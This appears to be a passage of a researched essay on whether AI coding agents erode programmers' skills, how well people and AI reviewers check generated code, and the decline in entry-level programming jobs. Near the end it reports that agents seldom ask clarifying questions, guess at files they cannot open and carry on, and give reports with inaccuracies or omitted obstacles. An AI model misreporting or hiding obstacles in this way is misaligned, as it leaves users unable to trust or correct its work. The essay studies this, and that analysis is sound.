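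But the study wasn't randomised, and more than the software changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower detection, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But the researchers didn't know the reason for referral for more than a third of the patients, so they could adjust for only some of the differences between the two groups.

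By a rough count, the five women among the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high rates to be followed by more ordinary ones.

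The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than before the doctors had the software. This is surprising because an earlier randomised trial found that the same device raised detection by about a fifth. The doctors may have got worse, with the software only partly making up for it, or the patients from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas to find. The data fit both explanations.

Budzyń and colleagues prefer the first explanation, and conclude from it that randomised trials could exaggerate the benefit of AI. The trials compare examinations with AI to examinations without it, so they exaggerate the benefit if the same doctors do both and using AI has made them worse at working alone.

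Productivity experiments on programmers could have the same flaw. Suppose a job takes ten hours by hand and eight with an agent, a saving of 20%. If the programmer gets rusty and needs 12 hours by hand but still eight with the agent, the saving rises to 33%, although the agent is no better. In METR's first trial, 16 developers took 19% longer on average with AI. In the second, the ten who returned took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a wide margin of error. Better tools are by far the most likely reason for the change, but comparing work with and without AI at one moment can't rule out some loss of skill.

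### Atrophy, or a lapse of attention

Skills atrophy from disuse, but the Polish doctors were still practising. They did nearly half of their examinations in the second period (648 of 1,382) without AI. People with decades of experience would be unlikely to lose a skill in three months while using it every week. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI, as if waiting for the software to point something out.

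In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called the change "skill reallocation." When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and focus on something else. A doctor might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole surface of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that people need when the automation is missing or wrong. This is reasonable as a general point, and it is close to the argument that programmers' skill is moving from writing code to judging it. But the Polish study didn't measure whether the doctors got better at anything else, and on the AI-free days no software was doing the part of the job they had become worse at.

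The letter recommends scheduled practice without AI and separate audits of performance with and without it. The audits are a good idea, but the Polish results are less encouraging about the practice, since the doctors' detection rate fell even though they already had AI-free days. If the cause was a habit of waiting for the software, a programmer who works without her agent one morning a week may still lose skills unless she pays full attention that morning.

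Budzyń and two of his co-authors, replying to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, said their study was a source of hypotheses and asked for proper trials. At the time, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

A later Norwegian trial tested for the effect and did not find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian trial counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

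| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The last two columns for Poland cover the same three months, on different days. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the tool before the last measurement. Pedersen and colleagues think this may explain the difference, because the lapse might occur only while people are using AI. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the software, since it didn't help them find more polyps. The Polish decline may also have been mostly in finding small growths, which the Norwegian measure leaves out. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination in Poland hardly changed.

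The Norwegian trial is too small to rule out harm. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the change in the odds of finding a polyp runs from a 24% decrease to a 12% increase, so a fall from 28% to about 23% is still possible. The inexperienced doctors found many more polyps when AI marked them on the screen, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they were no better afterwards than before, so the markers did not teach them how to look for polyps.

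### What pilots kept and what they lost

Airline pilots have worked with automation far longer. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took the automation away in stages. According to Inside Science, they first turned off the autopilot, so the pilots had to steer but could follow the computer's instructions. Then they turned off the flight director, which gives those instructions, so the pilots had to work out their course from the instruments. Finally they turned everything off, and the crew had to keep track in their heads of where they were, where they were going and where they should be.

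The Flight Safety Foundation tabulated the share of tasks in which a pilot strayed significantly from the right speed, altitude or course. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that the pilots' handling of the controls and scanning of the instruments held up well, even among those who said they rarely practised. They did worse at thinking tasks, such as building and updating a mental picture of the plane's position without a map display, which Casner called "flat-out intellectual work."

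This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected manual control to deteriorate, but it supports her claim that operators lose track of what the plant is doing when they only watch it. Casner's team thought that whether pilots keep their thinking skills may depend on how actively they follow the flight while the automation is on. According to Inside Science, the team recommended extra practice in the air or in simulators and suggested that airlines could teach pilots to monitor the automation actively on long flights.

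The study compared levels of automation and didn't test the same pilots before and after years of automated flying. Some of the pilots may never have been good at navigating without a map, so the study is better evidence about which skills are weak in pilots who rely on automation than about how far any skill has fallen.

### Workers who did better after using AI

Other workers improved. Yao describes a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of a call centre where an AI assistant helped staff answer customers' chats. During outages, workers who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. If they had been losing skill, they should have slowed down. But the assistant helped novices and less skilled workers most, and they were still learning the job. The result is therefore good evidence that people can learn from such a tool, but weaker evidence that experienced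 workers keep their skills while using one. Handling chats faster also doesn't necessarily mean giving better answers.

The experiment with patent lawyers is a better test of veterans. Using AI made the seniors better at working without it, but not the average junior. Under the registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), a computer assigned about two-thirds of the lawyers to get a specialised AI tool and training, both for test tasks and for their daily work. At the start and again three months later, everyone was to draft part of a patent from an inventor's notes and criticise two other drafts, within four hours. Experts who didn't know who had used AI would mark the results.

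Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the Polish comparison. The main limit is that three months may be long enough to pick up ideas from a tool but too short to lose professional skills. The lawyers received both the tool and training, so either could have caused the gain. Google helped run the experiment, which tested its own tool.

Law students showed a similar pattern in University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, where those who had used AI to pull together their source materials also did better on a later analysis without it. They may have done better because they understood the materials better by then, and students have little existing skill to lose.

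One difference between these groups and the doctors is the kind of help the tool gave them. A lawyer reads the AI's draft, questions it and can reuse a good phrase later. A doctor sees a box around a polyp, with no explanation of why that patch of bowel deserved a second look. A coding agent can give either kind of help. A programmer may learn something if the agent explains that 40 divides exactly by 20 and she reads the explanation, but if she only sees that the tests passed, she learns about as little as the doctor does from the box.

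### Which programming skills look like the ones that faded

Programming has almost nothing in common with holding a plane steady. The nearest equivalent is typing, which isn't the skill people worry about losing. Writing code "by hand" depends on recall and reasoning, so it belongs with the pilots' weaker skills. That helps to explain why Malouf could still structure a program but couldn't write the code. The procedures that the Finnish accountants forgot were also knowledge, not physical skills.

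The pilots' mental picture most resembles a programmer's picture of a running system. To predict what the new page-count formula will do, she has to follow the value of `total` through the code and remember that the phone app has its own copy. An engineer who has only approved an agent's changes for six months may have a badly outdated picture. She can easily recover some of it by rereading the code when work is quiet, but not during a live outage, when her position is closest to the pilot's.

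Looking for polyps resembles reviewing a code change for mistakes, because in both tasks the main danger is overlooking something. If the Polish result is real, reviewers who are used to an AI tool that marks suspicious lines should catch fewer mistakes when it is off, even if they know as much about programming as ever. A study could detect this by planting mistakes in code and counting how many the reviewers find without the tool, but a test of programming knowledge would miss it.

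These cases offer little evidence about design. Patent drafting is perhaps the closest, since a lawyer has to decide what to claim and how to divide it up, and the seniors improved at it. That is weak evidence that experienced designers are less likely to lose their skills than experienced debuggers.

### A trial that could measure atrophy

The ideal experiment would take programmers who had never used AI, give it to a random half of them, and test everyone's unaided skills over several years. It is probably too late for that, because most professionals already use AI. Taking it away from half of them for a year would also be hard. METR warns that people are even less willing to volunteer when each person must work either entirely with AI or entirely without it.

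In a more practical trial, researchers could recruit 240 programmers with at least five years' experience who use agents every day. Half, chosen at random, would spend half a day a week fixing real bugs without AI, while the others worked as usual. This would also test Osmani's advice to write some code without the agent every week.

All participants would take a two-hour test without AI at the start and after four, eight and twelve months. They would trace a fault in unfamiliar code, predict what a changed formula does with awkward inputs, review a change that contains planted mistakes, and sketch a design. They could use manuals and ordinary web search, so that forgotten syntax didn't affect the result too much. The tests would need supervision, since some of Shen and Tamkin's pilot participants used AI against the rules. They would also need several versions of equal difficulty in random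 order, and markers who didn't know which group anyone was in. Participants would learn something from repeating the test, but both groups would learn the same amount.

The number 240 comes from a standard calculation. A two-group trial needs about 174 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. If starting scores correlate at 0.7 with later scores, adjusting for them cuts that to about 89. Allowing for a quarter of the participants to drop out raises that to about 119 per group. At METR's original rate of $150 an hour, eight hours of testing for 240 people would cost $288,000. The weekly practice would cost more, but the employers would still get their bugs fixed, only more slowly.

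People who hate working without AI would probably abandon the practice, and dropping them from the study would leave only enthusiasts in the practice group. So the researchers should keep testing everyone and compare the groups as first assigned, whether or not people did their half-days of practice.

After the last test, everyone would work without AI for three weeks and take a short test each week. This relearning period matters because many participants may have lost skill before the trial began. Their scores could then stay flat all year because the loss had already happened. The trial would also need a comparison group of programmers who still write most of their code by hand, nearly a quarter of developers in the JetBrains survey. They would take the same weekly tests, and if agent users improved much more than they did, the extra gain would probably be old skill coming back.

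| Scores without AI over the year | Three weeks without AI | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fall without practice, hold with it | Quick recovery | Atrophy that is cheap to prevent and to reverse |
| Fall in both groups | Little recovery | Serious atrophy that half a day a week doesn't prevent |
| Flat in both groups | Agent users gain more than hand coders | Skill lost before the trial began |
| Flat in both groups | Everyone gains about the same | No sign of atrophy in what the tests cover |

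The planted mistakes would also show how many more errors reviewers miss when their skills have declined. The trial might still miss a slow decline because it would last only a year.

Companies could learn something sooner from outages of their AI services, as the call-centre researchers did. They could compare how long programmers took to fix ordinary bugs during an outage with how long the same people took before they had agents. The comparison would be less reliable than in a call centre, where customers are waiting for an answer. A programmer can often leave a bug until the agent is working again, like the survey respondent who would wait for the LLM to come back. The records would then contain only the bugs that somebody felt able to fix alone.

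## Whether code can be checked by people who no longer write it

Skill at reviewing code matters only as long as someone has to review it. When accountants stopped adding columns by hand, nobody had to check the spreadsheet's sums. Programmers stopped writing machine instructions, and almost nobody reads the ones a compiler produces. If an LLM is the next tool of this kind, programmers can safely stop reading code as well as writing it.

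### One page count, three tools

Suppose the programmer at the online shop has to count pages of orders from scratch, and makes the old mistake again.

In a spreadsheet, she puts the number of orders in cell A1 and types the old faulty formula next to it as `=INT(A1/20)+1`. The mistake is in this one line, which she wrote herself. For 40 orders, the formula gives 3, one too many, every time and on any computer.

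With a compiler, she writes `pages = total / 20 + 1;` in C. Two compilers may choose different machine instructions for that line, but the rules of C determine what the instructions must compute, so the answer is again 3. She can find and fix the mistake in her own line without looking at the machine instructions.

A programmer using an LLM types "Show a customer's past orders, twenty to a page, and the number of pages." The model might answer with `(total + 19) // 20` today and `max(1, (total + 19) // 20)` tomorrow. Both give 2 pages for 40 orders, but for a customer with no orders, the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. Both fit her request, because she never mentioned such customers. If the screen shows "page 1 of 0", she can blame her request or the model's choice, and she has to read a line she didn't write to fix it.

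| Question | Spreadsheet formula | Compiler | LLM given a request in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the instruction exact? | Yes | Yes | Seldom; the model fills the gaps |
| Does the same input give the same result? | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| Who causes the errors? | Whoever wrote the formula | Almost always the programmer | The person asking, the model, or both |
| How do people find them? | By checking results and formulas | By testing, then correcting their own line | By testing, or by reading code they didn't write |

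Spreadsheet users make plenty of errors, as Panko's audits showed, but the errors are in formulas they chose.

People often blame the difference on randomness. An LLM normally picks each word partly by chance, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that LLM services give varying answers even with that chance switched off. In its experiment, a small model gave 80 different answers when it was sent the same request 1,000 times, according to Morph's article of the same title. The main cause was that the number of requests a server handles together keeps changing, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). Once the researchers corrected for that, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the first version of the fix added about 60% to the computing time.

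Models can be made repeatable, with tradeoffs, but that would not solve the programmer's problem. A perfectly repeatable model would still have to choose what a customer with no orders sees, and she still wouldn't know what it had chosen. The shop's customers hardly notice the randomness anyway, because the model writes the line once and the shop then runs it for years.

Randomness does more harm to trust. A C programmer who has checked once how integer division drops the remainder can rely on it for the rest of her career. She can't assume that an agent that correctly handled a customer with no orders last month will do so again. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites tests in which changing only a prompt's format, not its meaning, moved accuracy by a median of 7.5 points. It also summarises *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), an analysis of 60,000 agent runs in which a benchmark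 score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run was picked.

### What convinced the assembly programmers

*The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of research on LLMs and compilers, calls an LLM that writes code from a request "the ultimate compiler front-end." On this view, people who insist on reading generated code are making the same mistake as the programmers who distrusted FORTRAN.

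Before 1954 almost everyone programmed in machine language or in assembly, which gives each machine instruction a short name. John Backus, who led the FORTRAN project at IBM, recalled in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that programmers saw their work as a creative art and had learned from experience that a machine couldn't do it efficiently. The systems then available to make programming easier slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten. Enthusiasts had added to the skepticism by advertising systems with "almost human abilities" that turned out to be clumsy and hard to use.

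IBM had a strong reason to try anyway. Programmers cost a computer centre at least as much as the machine, and debugging took up a quarter to a half of the machine's time, so programming and debugging could make up three-quarters of the running costs. But IBM's new 704 computer made the task harder. Earlier machines did arithmetic on fractional numbers so slowly that nobody noticed other waste. The 704 did it quickly, which made inefficient code easy to notice. Backus's team believed that if FORTRAN's programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones, people might well refuse to use it.

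The doubts that Backus described were therefore mainly about speed, and people could settle them by timing the programs. Backus and Heising reported in *FORTRAN* (1964) that its programs usually compared well with handwritten code if the user wrote sensible loops. Not everybody was persuaded quickly. Jan Lee, who chaired the 1978 session where Backus told this history, admitted that he had still been "steadfastly resisting" in 1959 (quoted in Backus, *Transcript of Presentation*).

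An early case is more useful for judging LLMs. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus et al., 1957) describes a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a job in four hours, using 47 statements. The compiler turned them into about 1,000 instructions. The output was wrong, but by studying it he found the faulty statement, rewrote it and got the right answer, without examining the machine's memory. He estimated that writing the job by hand might have taken three days, plus time to debug it.

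Programmers could safely forget assembly because FORTRAN kept their mistakes in the language they were working in. They still made mistakes, although the FORTRAN team had promised in a 1954 report to "virtually eliminate coding and debugging." With an AI agent, the programmer works in English and the mistake appears in Python.

Some people still need assembly, including compiler writers, programmers who write the first instructions an operating system runs, and cryptographers whose code must take the same time to run whatever the secret key is. Security researchers read it because viruses come without source code. A profession can evidently leave a skill to a small group, as long as everyone else's tools are dependable.

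### How well people review

Reading a whole program is slow, so researchers have proposed that people check something shorter, such as an assertion, a line that must be true whenever the program runs correctly. For the page count, an LLM might suggest `pages * 20 >= total`, which means that the pages have room for all the orders. This assertion is true but misses the fault, because the faulty formula's 3 pages also have room for 40 orders. Adding `(pages - 1) * 20 < total`, which means that one page fewer would not have enough room, catches the fault. But if the shop wants to show one page to a customer with no orders, the second assertion raises a false alarm, since 0 is not less than 0.

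*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports an experiment with 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. Each judged ten assertions about short functions, half of them wrong. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of the wrong ones as wrong. They were about equally confident in all their answers, at roughly 4 on a scale of 0 to 5.

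One function returned the items that two lists have in common. Of the people shown its correct assertion, 92% accepted it. Of those shown the wrong one, only 10% noticed that the assertion fails when the first list contains the same item twice. People took 97 seconds on average to accept a wrong assertion and 123 seconds to catch one. Explanations in plain English didn't help. People who read an incomplete explanation did worse than people who read an exact one, and felt more confident than people who read none.

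The assertions came from older models, and the study covered only short exercises. Mistakes in practice are also much rarer than one in two, which probably makes them harder to spot, given what Bainbridge reported about watching for rare events. Still, the result weakens the case for replacing code with something easier to check.

Suspicion of AI doesn't seem to fix this. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed Python files. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as written by an LLM. Reviewers looked at the labelled passages for up to 60% longer, but their eyes moved across the code in the same way, so they apparently read it no more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults in the code but didn't count how many the reviewers found. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward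 LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) reports an experiment with 111 master's students and 14 professionals. Participants abandoned the patch they had chosen when they learned that an LLM had written it, whatever its technical merit, which doesn't help to separate good patches from bad ones.

Reviewers at work also have more to read. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, cites data on more than 10,000 developers in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes and review time per change rose by 91%. If reviewers were working for all of that time, total review time would nearly quadruple (1.98 × 1.91), but some of it is probably time that changes spend waiting in a queue. Michels and colleagues cite other team data in which review time rose by 441%. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises a study that found many AI-written changes got no review at all.

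### Whether reviewers need to have written code

Research on beginners gives some support to Karpathy's claim that people can review code they would struggle to write. According to *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (2021), students tend to learn to trace code (follow it step by step) and explain it before they can write comparable code. But *Mining Hierarchies with Conviction* (2024), which analysed beginners' test scores, found that writing and explaining depend on each other more as students improve. A course that dropped writing might therefore hold back reading too, though a pattern in test scores can't establish that.

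The language of AI-written code rarely makes it hard to check. *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?* (2026) graded 5,027 Python files from coding agents and found that more than 90% of the constructs were at a basic level. But basic code can still contain errors that are hard to see. The shop's faulty formula has only one division and one addition, and a beginner could read it without noticing anything wrong.

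Programming knowledge seems to help even people who never look at the code. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, had 100 students build small web applications by prompting alone. Scores on a computer science test correlated with the quality of the applications at 0.39, and skill at writing prose correlated at 0.29. The computer science result held after controlling for general reasoning ability. A correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the differences in quality between students' applications.

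Experience shows more clearly in what people do. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe surveyed 162 vibe coders for *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a third of them professionals, a third novices and a third people with no programming background. All three groups knew that AI-written code can be bad. About 45% of the professionals said they always check it before use, and only people with no programming background said they never do. Less experienced people also found the code harder to understand when something went wrong, and tended to prompt again instead of debugging. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) found that scientists who program trust the AI more than themselves if they have less than about four years' experience, while those with more experience trust themselves more. Over half of the scientists check code by running it, which would reveal the blank page only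 if they happened to try 40 orders.

Kaufman and Murali's experiment points the other way, since neither experience nor skill at Python predicted who judged the assertions correctly. But their participants averaged 27 years old, and most had between one and ten years of experience, so the study included few veterans. Judging a dense line of logic may also be a separate skill that ordinary programming doesn't teach.

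There is fairly good evidence that people check code better if they have learned to program, but almost none on whether they must keep writing code to check it well. These studies all compare people with more and less experience at a single point in time, and none follows expert reviewers after they stop writing code. A company therefore has better grounds for requiring junior programmers to learn to write code than for requiring veterans to keep writing it.

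### Letting machines do the checking

Supporters of hands-off development would say that human reviewers were never very good, so it makes sense to compare them with tests, AI reviewers and mathematical proofs.

Some evidence supports their view. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) compared human-written standard utility programs with an AI agent's own versions by running both on random input, a method called fuzz testing. The AI-written programs failed less often. Fuzz testing is good at finding programs that crash or hang, and it needs no statement of what the program is for. For the same reason, it would miss the error in the shop's page count, which never causes a crash.

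Ordinary tests compare a program's answers with the correct ones, which somebody has to supply. *Between the Commits* (2026) traced the development of a program written entirely by an AI. About 14% of the steps the researchers checked introduced an error, and tests written by the same AI caught the errors before the code was saved. However, such tests catch slips but not misunderstandings. If an AI wrongly treats a customer with no orders as having zero pages, it will write a test that expects zero, and the test will pass. Farrag calls this circular validation.

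AI reviewers do very well on familiar bugs. For *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a researcher planted five textbook mistakes, including the shop's bug, an off-by-one error in splitting results into pages. Claude found all five in every run. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100% for mistakes that only someone who knew the business could recognise. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known rates. In all five runs, the reviewer questioned whether the data were sorted but declared the function correct. Adding models from other companies didn't remove the gaps. Each experiment used only five functions, but the pattern makes sense, because a reviewer can't notice a departure from a rule it has never seen.

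In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models 90 changes to review, all made by agents to Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong. The models could run the code and write their own tests. The best model at its most careful setting still accepted 45% of the wrong changes, and the weakest model at its least careful setting accepted 78%.

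Even so, such a reviewer is worth having. Shen and colleagues estimate that about one in six of the Django changes that pass the usual tests is wrong. On average across all their settings, the AI reviewer lets 45% of those through and rejects about 9% of the good ones, which would leave roughly one accepted change in eleven wrong. The largest model's reviews cost about nine cents each, so almost any improvement would cover the expense if a missed mistake cost $5,000, as in the earlier invented example. But the remaining errors would still be far too many for a team to ignore.

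A person and an AI reviewing code together don't necessarily combine their strengths. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received an AI's review along with the code. They reported additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

The most ambitious approach is to prove the code correct. A programmer writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and a proof-checking program confirms that the code meets it for every possible input. *Djinnlang* (2026) presents a language in which people write only specifications, while an LLM writes the code and the proofs. The system also requires a proof that only one behaviour satisfies the specification, so nobody needs to read the code. It would reject a specification of the shop's page count that didn't cover customers with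 no orders, and the programmer would have to decide the case she forgot.

This comes closest to making an LLM behave like a compiler, although its creators say the proofs are expensive for now. It also brings back much of the work the programmer had given up. Djinnlang's creators say their rule makes a specification language nearly the same thing as a programming language. Somebody must write the exact statement or judge one drafted by an LLM, and the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment missed half of the wrong statements.

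### Something to match, or nothing

Automatic checking works best when the right answer already exists. By October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, a job that used to take teams of volunteers years. The work suits agents because a computer can check the result against the original game, so an agent can keep trying without anyone reading its attempts. A match doesn't show that the source code is easy to read or that the original game had no bugs, but the aim is to reproduce the game, not to improve it.

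A program translated into another language is nearly as easy to check as the games. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), agents translated six programs of about 6,000 to 23,000 lines, and researchers checked the translations with test suites. A person had to intervene 29 times, but only three of those interventions were design decisions. The check is weaker than with the games because a translation can pass every test and still differ from the original in ways the tests don't cover.

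The shop's order page has no original to match, so no test of it can be right or wrong until someone decides what a new customer should see. Shen and colleagues had the same problem with their Django changes. For 32 of the 55 incorrect changes, the written request may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked. When they excluded those changes, they could no longer show that extra effort made any of the models a better reviewer. Some of the apparent reviewing errors were disagreements about what people had asked for.

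An agent could ask the user when a request is unclear, but in the coding sessions collected for *SWE-chat* (2026), agents such as Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only 3% of turns. Some of the other requests were presumably clear enough, but the model must have filled many of the gaps in the rest itself.

A programmer who doesn't read the code depends on the agent to tell her what it filled in. Agents' reports are mostly accurate. In *Between the Commits*, Claude was right 94% of the time when it reported or verified a fact, but 79% of the time when it proposed a design fix. Roughly one response in four or five contained at least one inaccuracy.

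An agent can also leave something out. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles than their predecessor did.

A spreadsheet shows an error when a formula refers to a deleted cell, and a compiler stops when it can't find a file. But an agent that can't open the shop's page-layout rules may guess what they say and carry on. A programmer who reads the change may notice the guess, while one who reads only the agent's summary probably won't find out until a customer reports the problem.

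## Entry-level jobs and the supply of experienced programmers

A profession can lose expertise even if none of its members forgets anything. If companies keep their experienced programmers but stop hiring beginners, too few people will have learned enough to replace the experienced ones when they retire. A company might once have given a bug like the online shop's blank page to a new graduate in her first month. Now that an agent can fix it in minutes, the company has less reason to hire her.

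### Young programmers in the payroll records

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses a sample of 3.5 to 5 million of these workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of their work an LLM could affect, and compares the two most exposed fifths with the other three. Software developers are in the most exposed fifth, along with accountants and customer service staff.

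Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the exposed occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, while employment in other occupations grew by about 10%. The exposed occupations therefore have about 19% fewer young workers than they would if they had kept pace with the others. Older workers show no comparable gap.

The usual estimate is that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by roughly 20% since late 2022, and Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) was still reporting that figure in October. The July 2026 update of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which draws on the same payroll data, shows large declines for this age group, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth for older developers.

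Earlier versions of the payroll study reported smaller gaps. The most quoted figure, 16%, comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) and is adjusted for shocks that hit whole firms. The 2026 version's headline figure of 19% is not, so the increase is partly due to a change of method. On the new measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025. The adjusted estimates also became less stable after the researchers improved how they match workers to occupations.

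The gap comes mostly from companies hiring fewer of these beginners, not from firing them. Young workers in exposed occupations now leave their jobs less often than they used to.

The ADP sample has very few firms with under ten employees, and its main figures leave out new firms, so it doesn't represent the whole economy. A large Census Bureau survey found a gap of only about 2 percentage points between the most and least exposed occupations by 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP data. But in professional, information and financial services, the gaps in the two sources were similar, at 21 and 23 points. Many programmers work in those industries, so the payroll figures are probably more reliable for young programmers than for young workers in general.

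### The profession is still growing

The United States has more software developers than ever. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, counts 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. He attributes the increase to demand. Software output per developer grew by 3.9% a year between 2003 and 2022 and has grown by 6% a year since then, but total software output has grown faster, by about 9.3% a year, so companies have needed more developers.

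His figures also suggest why hiring might slow. If output grows by 9.3% a year and output per developer by 3.9%, the number of developers grows by about 5.2%. If output per developer grows by 6%, that falls to 3.1%, unless cheaper software makes customers buy even more. Bessen warns that this growth in demand can end. Textile mills kept hiring for more than a century as cloth got cheaper, until people had as much cloth as they wanted.

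In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) found a sharper slowdown in a broader group of about 5.7 million "coders", which includes web developers, database administrators and some scientists. The group grew by nearly 5% a year before ChatGPT and by about 1% a year afterwards. They estimate that growth since ChatGPT has been about three percentage points a year slower than it would have been if each industry had kept the same share of coders, which adds up to roughly 500,000 jobs. They don't claim that AI eliminated those jobs, since many would-be coders presumably found other work.

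### How much other causes explain

Several other things happened to programmers at about the same time. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, cites two papers that found hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to decline between those two dates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap for young workers hardly changes (17.8 points instead of 17.9) when they account for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. That test is weaker than it looks, because the sensitivity figures date from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods. Their better argument is that the gap kept widening for years after rates peaked.

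Companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. In the most exposed occupations, young workers' employment rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, and the other 17 took young workers' relative employment well below its 2018 and 2019 level. Over-hiring better explains the slowdown in the industries that employ the most coders. Crane and Soto find that total employment in those industries is close to its pre-pandemic trend.

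A change in US tax law also took effect in 2022. Companies had been able to deduct the cost of developing software, including developers' salaries, in the year they spent the money, but now they had to spread the deduction over five years. A firm that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers could deduct at most $200,000 in the first year, so it owed tax on at least $800,000 that it had already spent. This could have discouraged hiring, but Crane and Soto find a similar slowdown in industries with few coders, where the change should have mattered less. The tax change also doesn't explain why companies kept adding older developers, whose salaries are usually higher.

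Remote work may have made beginners less attractive to employers, since they learn less when they don't sit near colleagues. One study found that remote work accounts for much of the fall in junior hiring. In the payroll data, however, adjusting for remote work only shrinks the gap from about 18 points to 15. The results may differ because the two studies used different data.

Education is the hardest explanation to rule out. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap falls from 18 points to 9. In a second sample it falls from 19 to 6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Among occupations where most workers have degrees, young people's employment fell whether or not the work was highly exposed to AI. Graduates may have a problem unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at what universities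 teach, in which case allowing for education hides part of its effect.

A glut of graduates explains less of the fall in the number of beginners with jobs. *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) reports an unemployment rate of about 7.1% among recent computer science and computer engineering graduates, and attributes part of it to the huge numbers who enrolled during the boom. More applicants would raise unemployment, but they wouldn't reduce the number of beginners with jobs.

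The timing suggests that AI became important only around 2024. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that with the strictest controls the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that the fall among young software developers has various causes. Crane and Soto's gap also widens mainly from the middle of 2024. Interest rates and over-hiring probably explain much of what happened to young programmers in 2022 and 2023. AI probably explains a growing part of what has happened since, but nobody yet knows how much.

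Even that part may not mean that AI was doing beginners' work. Hiring and firing are expensive, so a company that expects agents to take over junior tasks next year may stop hiring juniors now. Crane and Soto point out that slower hiring therefore shows at least that companies expect AI to make programmers more productive.

### One task, easy for a senior and hard for a junior

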